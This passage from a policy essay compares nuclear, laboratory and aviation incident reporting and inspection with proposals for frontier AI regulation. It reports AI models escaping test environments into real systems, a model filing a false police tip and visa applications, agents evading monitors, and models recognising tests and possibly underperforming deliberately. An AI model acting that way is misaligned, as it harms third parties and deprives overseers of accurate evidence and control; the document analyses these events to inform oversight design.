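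The tip hurt nobody, so it would not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident. Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from 2027, with a 72-hour deadline, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. Suppose a rule did cover a model's false statements to the police and gave the developer 72 hours to report them.

If the clock started at the occurrence, the report was due on 21 July and Anthropic was 78 days late. If it started at discovery, the report was due on 1 October and the company was six days late. If it had started only once Anthropic's lawyers found the tip reportable, and they had done so on 5 October, the deadline would have been 8 October and the company would have met it. If it had required a declared emergency, it would probably never have started, because few companies would declare an emergency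 over a web form.

The date on which Anthropic should have known is much harder to fix. On 24 July it learned that its models had broken into real systems during tests, and a critic could argue that it should then have checked everything its models had recently done online. By about the start of September, Anthropic had run automated monitors over the records of recent internal evaluations. But those evaluations involved unreleased models, and the monitors searched for escapes from test environments and mistakes in how staff had set those environments up, so they could easily have missed a public model using the live internet as intended. Depending on which argument a court accepted, the report might have been due in July, in September or on 1 October.

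A fixed review period would avoid this dispute. If developers had to review the records of any unsupervised session on the live internet within seven days, Anthropic's review would have been due by 25 July. A 72-hour clock starting then would have required a report by 28 July, ten weeks before the police heard. Anthropic would still have had to recognise the tip as a problem during its review. It has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

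The delay did little damage because the tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic could not have found this out alone. The police found the tip in their records and confirmed what had happened to it only after the company contacted them, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the tip had gone through, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for someone the model had made up.

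A reporting deadline on its own could have shortened the last nine days, but not the first 72, which were a failure of monitoring. Anthropic also discovered in late September that a model had submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. It told the department on 8 October, a day after it told the police and a day before it published its report. The timing suggests that the company held back the individual notices until the report was nearly ready.

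The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement left the penalties unclear. It also did not specify when the notification period starts. Anthropic could argue that nine days was reasonably prompt for a company still investigating, while the police were counting from July.

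In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) sees at least three clocks in the Philadelphia case. The task force has since put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. That process will need to specify which clock applies.

### A short notice and a later analysis

The police needed to know about the tip before anyone could explain why the model had sent it. An AI rule should therefore require a short notice first and an analysis later, as the reactor and select agent rules do.

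For the most urgent events, developers and the regulator could agree on a list of alerts, much as nuclear plants agree their emergency levels. Staff would have 24 hours to review each listed alert. If it showed a reportable event, they would have another 24 hours to send the notice, the limit Ortega proposes. If they left the alert unread, the notice clock would start anyway when the review period ended. In the example of the stolen weights, the alert arrived at noon on 4 June, so the notice would be due by noon on 6 June, two weeks before the engineer read the alert. If staff discovered an event in some other way, they would have to report it within 24 hours of discovery.

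The notice would name the model and state what happened, when it happened, which outside systems it affected and whether it was continuing. "Not known" would be an acceptable answer, as it is for some questions on the select agent form. The developer would tell the affected organisation first and then the regulator, as a reactor operator notifies state or local agencies before the NRC. The affected organisation and the regulator both need a contact point with someone on duty. When OpenAI finally told Australia about the Medicare breach, it emailed a general public inbox. The regulator should also be able to ask the developer to keep a line open during a serious event, as the NRC can.

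The analysis would be due 60 days after discovery, or an interim version if the work was unfinished. Voluntary federal guidance published in October 2026 already asks developers for most of what the analysis would contain. According to Hoefer, it asks them to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, investigate the root cause and write an after-action report. The analysis should also give the date on which staff last reviewed the relevant logs, much as a laboratory reporting a loss gives the date of its last inventory. This would help the regulator tell a well-hidden event from one that nobody had looked for.

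Listed test results could have the seven-day deadline, and the least urgent information could go into regular reports.

A short deadline will produce false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer's monitoring tools raise 205 listed alerts a year and that five are real. If every alert went straight to the regulator, about 98% of the notices would be false. If the 24-hour review removed nine-tenths of the false ones, 25 notices would remain, 20 of them false. Ten such developers would send 250 notices a year, or about one every working day. That volume is manageable, since the NRC already receives a little over 200 nonemergency notifications a year from power reactors.

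The larger risk is that officials who see four false alarms for every real one will stop taking the notices seriously. To reduce false alarms, the regulator could review the list yearly and drop alerts that are almost never real. Developers should also be able to withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty. But if staff review alerts before sending a notice, they may dismiss a real warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

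Early notices also carry a legal risk. Hoefer warns that a candid report may reveal what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A notice written within a day will contain guesses, and a company that expects to defend them in court will have its lawyers remove as much as they can. The law could waive penalties for honest errors in the first notice if the developer corrects them promptly, while still holding it responsible for the event itself.

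## Inspections and investigations after a report

The company writes the report, so the regulator learns only what staff noticed and decided to include. To find out the rest, someone from outside has to examine the equipment and records and talk to the people involved. Nuclear, laboratory and aviation authorities can all do this, but they organise it differently.

### Resident inspectors

When a US nuclear plant reports a problem, a government inspector is usually already on site. The NRC began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the agency. The inspectors work at the plant full time. They watch tests and repairs, attend meetings and read the plant's internal problem reports.

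Section 50.70 of the nuclear rules requires the company to give inspectors free office space and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally have to leave after seven years at one plant, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

The arrangement has caused friction. A 1994 consultants' study commissioned by several utilities found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Longstreth and colleagues recount that 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. In 1997, congressional auditors made the opposite complaint, that the NRC was letting plants leave safety problems uncorrected. In 2000, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades each inspection finding by its effect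 on risk, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. Plants with worse findings get more inspections.

Executive Order 14300 also directed the NRC to revise this process to reduce unnecessary burdens. Longstreth and colleagues want a more efficient NRC but warn that too much restructuring could slow the agency down and damage public confidence. For event reports, the main thing to watch is inspectors' hours at the plants, because an inspector with less time is less likely to notice something the company did not report.

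### Choosing an inspection team

Resident inspectors look into an event first, and NRC managers then decide whether to send a team. Under Management Directive 8.3, an internal procedure, managers check whether the event meets any of a list of conditions, such as the loss of a safety function, repeated failures of safety equipment or a fault that other plants may share. If it does, analysts estimate the conditional probability of core damage, which the agency also uses to identify precursors.

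| Estimated probability of core damage | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No extra inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No extra inspection, or a special inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented inspection team |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented inspection team or incident investigation team |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team |

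Most of the ranges offer a choice because analysts make the estimate within days, when many facts are still missing. Managers can send the larger team when the estimate is very uncertain.

A special inspection usually involves a few people from the NRC's regional office. An augmented inspection team adds specialists from elsewhere in the agency. This team establishes what happened, and the NRC decides in later inspections whether the company broke any rules. Headquarters runs an incident investigation team and excludes anyone who has had a significant part in overseeing the plant, because the team also examines whether the NRC's own decisions contributed to the event.

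Research reactors get special inspections too, although the figures in the table are for power reactors. In February 2021, a reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in Maryland shut down automatically when radiation levels rose during a restart. Staff declared an alert, and the NRC began a special inspection six days later. Inspectors found that workers had not properly latched a fuel element into place during refuelling, so it moved, lost its cooling and partly melted. They traced the mistake to weak training and procedures. The NRC did not allow the reactor to restart until March 2023.

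### The hole at Davis-Besse

Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated that the damage had raised the probability of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000, which is 6,000 times the usual threshold for a precursor.

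Nobody had reported the hole to the agency because nobody had discovered it, but there had been signs for years. Rust and dried acid clogged the filters on the plant's radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two instead of monthly. A photograph from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and workers did not clean all of them off.

The GAO concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known about some signs of leakage and corrosion at Davis-Besse but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on. The NRC also considered the plant a good performer, and so inspected it less than it would have inspected a troubled one.

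The NRC had a last chance in 2001, when it asked plants of this type to check their nozzles for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the operator, wanted to wait until its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements its employees had made to the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid.

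Davis-Besse had a licensed design, a duty to report and government inspectors on site. The inspectors had enough access to find the problem, but they had no reason to connect dirty filters with a corroded lid and were not in the habit of telling specialists about things they could not explain.

### An unreported infection at Texas A&M

The select agent programme inspects laboratories when they register and periodically afterwards, but it has no resident inspectors. Its inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any records. If they find serious violations, the programme can suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration, which makes it illegal for the laboratory to keep working with select agents. The programme can also refer cases to the health department's inspector general for fines, or to the FBI if it suspects a crime.

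In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber that the laboratory used to expose mice to airborne *Brucella*. Doctors diagnosed the disease in April, but the university did not report it to CDC. A year later, a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, used the state's open records law to obtain documents that revealed the infection, and the university then filed a report. The group later revealed that blood tests had shown that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

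CDC suspended all of the university's select agent work on 30 June 2007 and sent inspectors in July. They found that vials were missing, that the university had run experiments CDC had not approved, and that people had worked with agents without authorisation. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

The inspection uncovered much more than the late report had described. It happened only because Texas A&M is a public university whose records outsiders can request. AI companies are private, so a watchdog would have to rely on leaks or on what the companies choose to publish.

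Confusion about what counted as an exposure may also have contributed. The GAO told Congress in October 2007 that laboratories needed a clearer definition to report consistently. The regulation now has one, but the government has since removed *Brucella* from the select agent list, so a laboratory would no longer have to report the same infection under these rules.

### Accident investigators and binding directives

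The FAA certifies aircraft designs, inspects airlines and runs air traffic control, so its own decisions may contribute to a crash. Congress therefore made the NTSB fully independent in 1975. European law also requires accident investigators to be independent of the aviation regulator.

The NTSB invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute technical experts, but not lawyers or insurers. Courts may not admit its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate, though litigants can still use the facts investigators gather in court. The board then makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer within 90 days but may reject.

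The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive when an aircraft, engine or part has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive may order an inspection, a repair or a change in how pilots fly the aircraft. Anyone who operates an aircraft that does not comply breaks the law on every flight. Other countries usually adopt the directives of the country that certified the design, so a crack found in one airline's aircraft can lead to inspections around the world.

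On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day the FAA, which regulates aviation, issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, reported a month later that four bolts had been missing, and finished its investigation in June 2025. The FAA could act on a suspicion within a day, while the NTSB had 17 months to work out why the bolts were missing. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision of factory workers. It also found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing had been ineffective, a criticism that an investigator within the FAA might have found harder to make.

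### What an AI investigator would examine

An investigator looking into an AI incident would need four kinds of evidence.

Logs show which systems a model reached, what commands it ran and when, but investigators can use them only if the company keeps them. After the Alaska Airlines accident, investigators had no cockpit voice recording because the recorder stored only two hours of sound and overwrote the accident audio before anyone switched it off. An AI developer should therefore have to preserve its logs as soon as it suspects an incident.

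Evaluation records show what the developer knew about the model before an incident. If a model breaks into a company's network, it matters whether earlier tests had shown that it could, and whether anyone had seen it ignore limits on where it could go.

The model is also evidence, because investigators can use it to rerun the event, as Anthropic did after its test intrusions. They need the exact version involved, along with its instructions and tools, since a later version may behave differently. Ortega proposes giving a government agency extensive "black-box" access, which means feeding the model inputs and studying its outputs, and some "white-box" access to its internal workings. The white-box access is meant to speed up the black-box investigation. Ortega does not expect it to explain why a model acted as it did, because the available tools could not do that reliably.

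Investigators use interviews to learn what the records leave out. OpenAI's logs can show that a monitoring tool flagged its agents in June, but investigators would have to ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue. The staff would probably answer more freely if they were protected by just culture rules like those in European aviation.

Ortega would let the agency give all relevant developers orders that resemble airworthiness directives. In July 2026, Anthropic voluntarily searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Such an order could have required every frontier developer to run the same search and check that its supposedly isolated tests had no route to the internet.

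The proposal draws on the NTSB for the power to investigate incidents and on the FAA for the power to order changes, but it gives both powers to one agency. If that agency had reviewed a developer's safety case before release and missed an obvious weakness, it would be investigating its own mistake. A separate investigator would avoid this. A cheaper alternative would be a team modeled on the NRC's incident investigation teams, with staff who had no part in the original review.

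### Who can demand the evidence today

The European Union has the broadest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The articles that grant these powers do not mention compulsory interviews with staff.

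California's powers are weaker. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not give it the right to enter a company's premises, examine a model or question employees. The state's attorney general can demand documents and testimony under general investigative powers, and can sue a large developer for breaking the law. But those investigative powers are for suspected violations, and an event below the reporting threshold may not be a violation.

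Congress has not given any federal agency a specific right to inspect a frontier model after an incident. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and enforces competition law, can use its general powers to demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony about unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

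### The European inquiry and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office has begun to use its powers in response to the break-ins at Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models attacked. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews story, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both developers had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

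On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. As of 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

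The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover the incidents. But people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that they could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

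The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against applying its duties before a model's release. Its article on the most powerful models requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from their development, as well as from their release and use. The reference to development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But the exemption is explicit, and a company could reasonably argue that the duty applies only to models that reach the market.

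The European Commission has a stronger case if a model was already on sale, because the exemption covers only activity before that point. OpenAI's attack involved an unreleased model alongside others. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that was meant to stay in a simulation but accidentally escaped it does not fit that definition well.

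If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission could investigate an older model already on the market but might have no power over a more capable one still in testing. A nuclear regulator with the same limit could not inspect a reactor until its operator began selling electricity.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises. The agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc (2026), *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

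Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. No further step had become public by early December, and the FTC had not announced a case against either company.

The FTC can use these demands to obtain much of the evidence a safety investigator would want, including sworn testimony, but it is looking for violations of consumer protection law. It can ask whether a company's advertising matched its safeguards, while an engineer would ask why the test network was open and whether other developers have made the same mistake. The FTC also uses the demands to prepare for possible litigation, so the companies will answer through their lawyers. This is close to the opposite of an NTSB investigation. The FTC may still publish useful facts, but its procedure isn't designed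 to get them to other developers quickly.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something closer to resident inspectors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law covering all frontier developers.

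Under the November proposal, companies would have to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices and risk controls (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The NRC's rule sets almost the same standard of access for resident inspectors. The proposal's other principles include mandatory testing and a government power to block releases and internal training if the risk is unacceptable.

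Anthropic has already tried part of this with the nonprofit METR. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing and staffing (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company announced in mid-October that the arrangement would continue with six METR evaluators, and that it could not veto their conclusions.

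The access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's work also led indirectly to the discovery of the fourth test intrusion.

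The arrangement still falls far short of nuclear inspection. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's findings, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers advance faster. METR could still disclose that redactions had occurred and share its main conclusions about risk. The NRC also withholds commercial secrets from its inspection reports, but it sees the secret evidence and can shut the plant down, while METR can only publish what Anthropic does not redact.

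*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess, but friendships are harder to regulate. Staffing is the weakest of the three objections, since two and a half people is at least comparable with the number of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. The lack of independent authority is the most serious, and Amodei's proposed law would partly address it by preventing companies from ending evaluators' access at will.

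The proposal does not specify what evaluators must do with their findings. Under its first principle, companies would share sensitive details of serious incidents with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". If a law kept the "or", a developer could tell only its evaluators, and the officials with the power to block a model might never learn of a reason to use it. Davis-Besse's inspectors were backed by a regulator and still did not fully pass on what they saw. An evaluator from a nonprofit would need a clear legal duty to notify the government, and protection against retaliation by the company for doing so.

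Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In the United States, these supervisors work for government agencies with legal powers over the bank, so the comparison supports public inspectors better than private ones. A government could still hire METR or a similar group for its expertise, as long as the evaluators answered to the government and the developer could not choose or dismiss them.

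Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

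## Where the comparison with AI fails

A law on AI reporting and inspection is worth passing only if methods from reactors, laboratories and airlines would work on AI. The argument that they would has three premises:

1. AI's worst harms are as severe as those of nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens.
2. The reporting systems in those industries prevent harm.
3. The conditions that make the systems work also hold for AI, or governments can create them.

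Ortega argues at length that the harms are similar, but spends much less time on the other two premises behind the conclusion that the older systems are "promising templates" for AI.

### What similar harm can show

Ortega calls a sector "security-critical" if its worst case could kill at least thousands of people within months, and offers these figures:

| Sector | Estimated worst case | Past events |
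|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 from cancer, in a 1975 NRC study | Chernobyl: about 4,000 cancer deaths, in one estimate |
| Aviation | None given | Tenerife collision, 1977: 583 deaths; 11 September attacks: about 3,000 |
| Life sciences | Tens of millions of deaths from an escaped pathogen | Soviet anthrax leak, 1979: 68 deaths |
| Frontier AI | At least thousands of deaths, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | None given |

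Aviation reaches thousands of deaths only because Ortega includes the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pilots' reports of faults and honest mistakes do not help to stop hijackers, so aviation's reporting system does little to prevent the harm that puts aviation on the list.

The AI figure is a forecast. In March 2025, Ortega thought released models did not yet pose such threats but might within a few years. OpenAI's warning about Astra's hacking ability suggests that the forecast has held up well so far. Planning for harm on this scale is reasonable, even though it has not happened.

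But the size of a harm does not show that reporting would prevent it. A dam collapse and an earthquake can each kill thousands of people. If engineers report cracks in a dam, its operator can lower the water level, but no one can use reports of small tremors to stop an earthquake.

The more severe a disaster would be, the more a working reporting system would be worth, but its value also depends on how likely it is to prevent one. Suppose a disaster would kill 5,000 people. A reporting duty with a 1 in 100 chance each year of preventing one would save 50 lives a year on average. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would save an average of one life every two years. Ortega's figures help estimate the death toll but not the chance of prevention, which depends on the other two premises.

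### Near misses over the Potomac

The evidence that reporting lowers accident rates is weak, as the European Commission's evaluation found, but writers on AI often treat the effect as established. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits incident monitoring with improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, praises the FAA's approval process and notes that only two people had died in US commercial aviation since 2010.

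A reporting system can help prevent an accident only if the authority acts on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in a little over three years, including 85 times when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Pilots had reported some such encounters, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

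People sometimes fail to act because they get used to warning signs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. It cites a review of 33 studies that found this pattern in aviation, nuclear power, healthcare, rail, and oil and gas. AI regulators might copy the reporting systems of two of these industries, aviation and nuclear power.

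### The dispute over the analogies

Most scholarly criticism concerns the third premise, that AI resembles the older industries in the ways that matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and names the main critics. Kaushik, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart points out that AI is digital and hard to detect. Sepasspour adds that it is developing fast and unpredictably, and Boudreaux and colleagues say that people disagree about its risks.

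Much of this criticism targets proposals for arms control or an international agency, and is weaker against a duty to report faults at an identifiable company. But the point about AI's general uses applies to reporting too. A reactor does one job, so its designers can list most of the ways it could go wrong.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the things compared differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts, provides examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not help Ortega's argument much, because Ortega justifies each part of the AI proposal by pointing to a similar rule in an older industry, and Hatz accepts that copying a policy directly requires close similarity.

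Others take positions in between. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's principles of documentation, responsibility and independent checking, but doubts that aviation's technical standards would apply directly to AI. It notes that AI, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen abilities and pose risks while still in development. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn’t law*, argue that nobody can directly analyse or audit today's AI systems against regulations, because their behaviour emerges from training rather than design. They still support regulation by an expert agency, which they think has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power.

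Barkett and colleagues defend the comparison on different grounds, comparing organisations rather than technologies. In each of the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, they find commercial or political pressure, false confidence from earlier successes, information that did not reach the people in charge, and weak outside oversight. They see all four problems at AI companies. They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them well, and acknowledge that the cases do not show how often such pressures end in failure.

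This argument is a good reason to want outside checks on AI companies, but it also shows a weakness in reporting, because staff who have come to see a warning sign as normal will not think to report it. The problem is worst for reporting triggers that depend on judgement.

### What a law could supply

A nuclear operator that hides a serious fault can lose its licence to run the plant. US law has no equivalent penalty for AI developers. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue a company must have to count as a large frontier developer.

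Legislators could create a licence, and *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme modelled on the way the FAA approves aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The developer could release the model only if it passed, and only under stated conditions. Staff could report departures from the listed requirements, which would partly make up for the lack of an approved design.

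*Certified Safe* also warns that a developer could evade the scheme by using an unapproved model internally. A power company has to send a reactor's electricity to the grid to sell it, and others will notice, but an AI developer can profit from a secret model, for example by having it write the company's software. Requiring permission before training would help, since few companies have enough computing equipment to train such a model.

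A licence could also discourage reporting, because a company whose business depends on its licence has more to fear from an honest report. A version of just culture would help if the law revoked licences only for concealment or gross negligence.

A regulator also needs staff who can understand the reports. Barkett and colleagues argue that people gain the expertise to evaluate frontier models by building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year. Ortega leaves open whether a government agency would be technically able to carry out the proposed investigations. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and information. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles and close oversight, urgently building up regulators' abilities, and adding specific rules over time.

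Regulators' limited understanding of AI is a stronger objection to licensing than to reporting. A regulator must understand a model well to certify it as safe, but needs to know much less to warn a company that a model has broken into its network. Regulators would also learn about failures from the reports. The older regulators depend on industry experts too. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The results were bad enough to justify paying for independent experts, and the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people able to test frontier models.

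Reporting also works better if companies learn from their rivals' failures. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes sharing such failures as a collective action problem, because a developer that admits a failure harms its reputation and cannot trust its competitors to admit theirs. A legal duty removes much of the problem by requiring every developer to report.

AI developers share some safety findings even without a law requiring it. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, and it published this result even though it favoured a competitor.

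However, test results are easier to share than technical details. An airline that reports a cracked bracket does not help its rivals compete, but an account of how a model evaded its monitors might reveal how the developer trains its models. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for a similar reason. A regulator could pass on the lesson and keep the details secret, but some lessons are hard to use without the details.

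### Learning from failures

When a pump fails at a nuclear plant, analysts can estimate the danger because they know roughly how often such pumps fail, from data the industry collected over decades. AI developers would not have a record that long even if a law required them to start collecting data now.

AI produces data quickly. A popular model handles far more conversations in a day than the world's airlines make flights in a year, and researchers can run the same test thousands of times. But incident counts mean little without usage figures. *A pragmatic classification framework* warns that a more harmful system can look the same as a more widely used one. Suppose one model causes 40 incidents in 200 million tasks and another causes 10 in 10 million. The second causes fewer incidents, but its rate per task is five times as high. A reporting law could solve this by requiring developers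 to disclose how much people use each model.

A longer-lasting problem is that AI models keep changing. A nuclear plant may use much the same pump for 40 years, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. Data on the old model may be of little use in judging the new one, so Barkett and colleagues want new safety evidence for each generation.

Aviation's accident databases inspired the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures whose original goal was to help developers avoid repeating one another's mistakes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed its 962 incidents and found that it had fallen short of that goal. The database relies mainly on news stories, which rarely explain the technical cause of a failure. Its editors began asking the companies involved for responses, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one.

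Richards and colleagues also describe an exception. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published detailed reports, which a researcher used with other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational ones. This was also an AI failure, but the investigators had the power to find out what happened. Much of the database's weakness therefore seems to come from a lack of such investigators, which a law could remedy, rather than from anything peculiar to AI.

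### Strangers who use the model

A nuclear operator reports faults in its own plant, but much of the danger from AI comes from people the developer does not know, working where it cannot observe them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many companies already monitor their systems but might not see the later effects of AI agents. For example, a developer may see someone's questions about chemistry but not what that person does in a laboratory.

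Sidhu and colleagues similarly point out that signs of trouble can be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of apps that use the model. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also ask how to count a failure that recurs across many deployments. If one flaw in a model harms customers of a thousand apps, a duty to report each incident could produce one report or a thousand, depending on how "incident" is defined.

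The rules for nuclear suppliers offer an answer to the counting problem, since a manufacturer reports a defect in a pump once, not once for each plant that bought it. Unlike a pump maker, a company that hosts its own model can also keep records of how customers use it. A law could require cloud providers and app makers to report as well, much as European law requires a report from everyone who sees a collision at an airport.

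Even so, each party may hold only a small part of the evidence. In August 2001 staff at a flight school in Minnesota became suspicious of a student, Zacarias Moussaoui, and called the FBI, which arrested him. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring with the September 11 hijackers. The school did what a reporting duty would require of an AI company with a suspicious customer, but FBI headquarters did not seek a warrant to search Moussaoui's computer before the attacks.

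### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a pump, a model may behave differently because it is being inspected. In Anthropic's reruns of its test intrusions, the newer models did harm only after recognising that they were in a simulation. A test may therefore show how a model behaves when it recognises a test, which could be better or worse than its behaviour elsewhere.

Any rule that requires a report when a model passes a listed test of dangerous ability has a serious weakness. If a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, the developer would have nothing to report, so the rule would miss models that were both capable and deceptive. *Certified Safe* lists the design of reliable experiments among the main obstacles to licensing, and a law cannot supply reliable tests that researchers have not yet developed.

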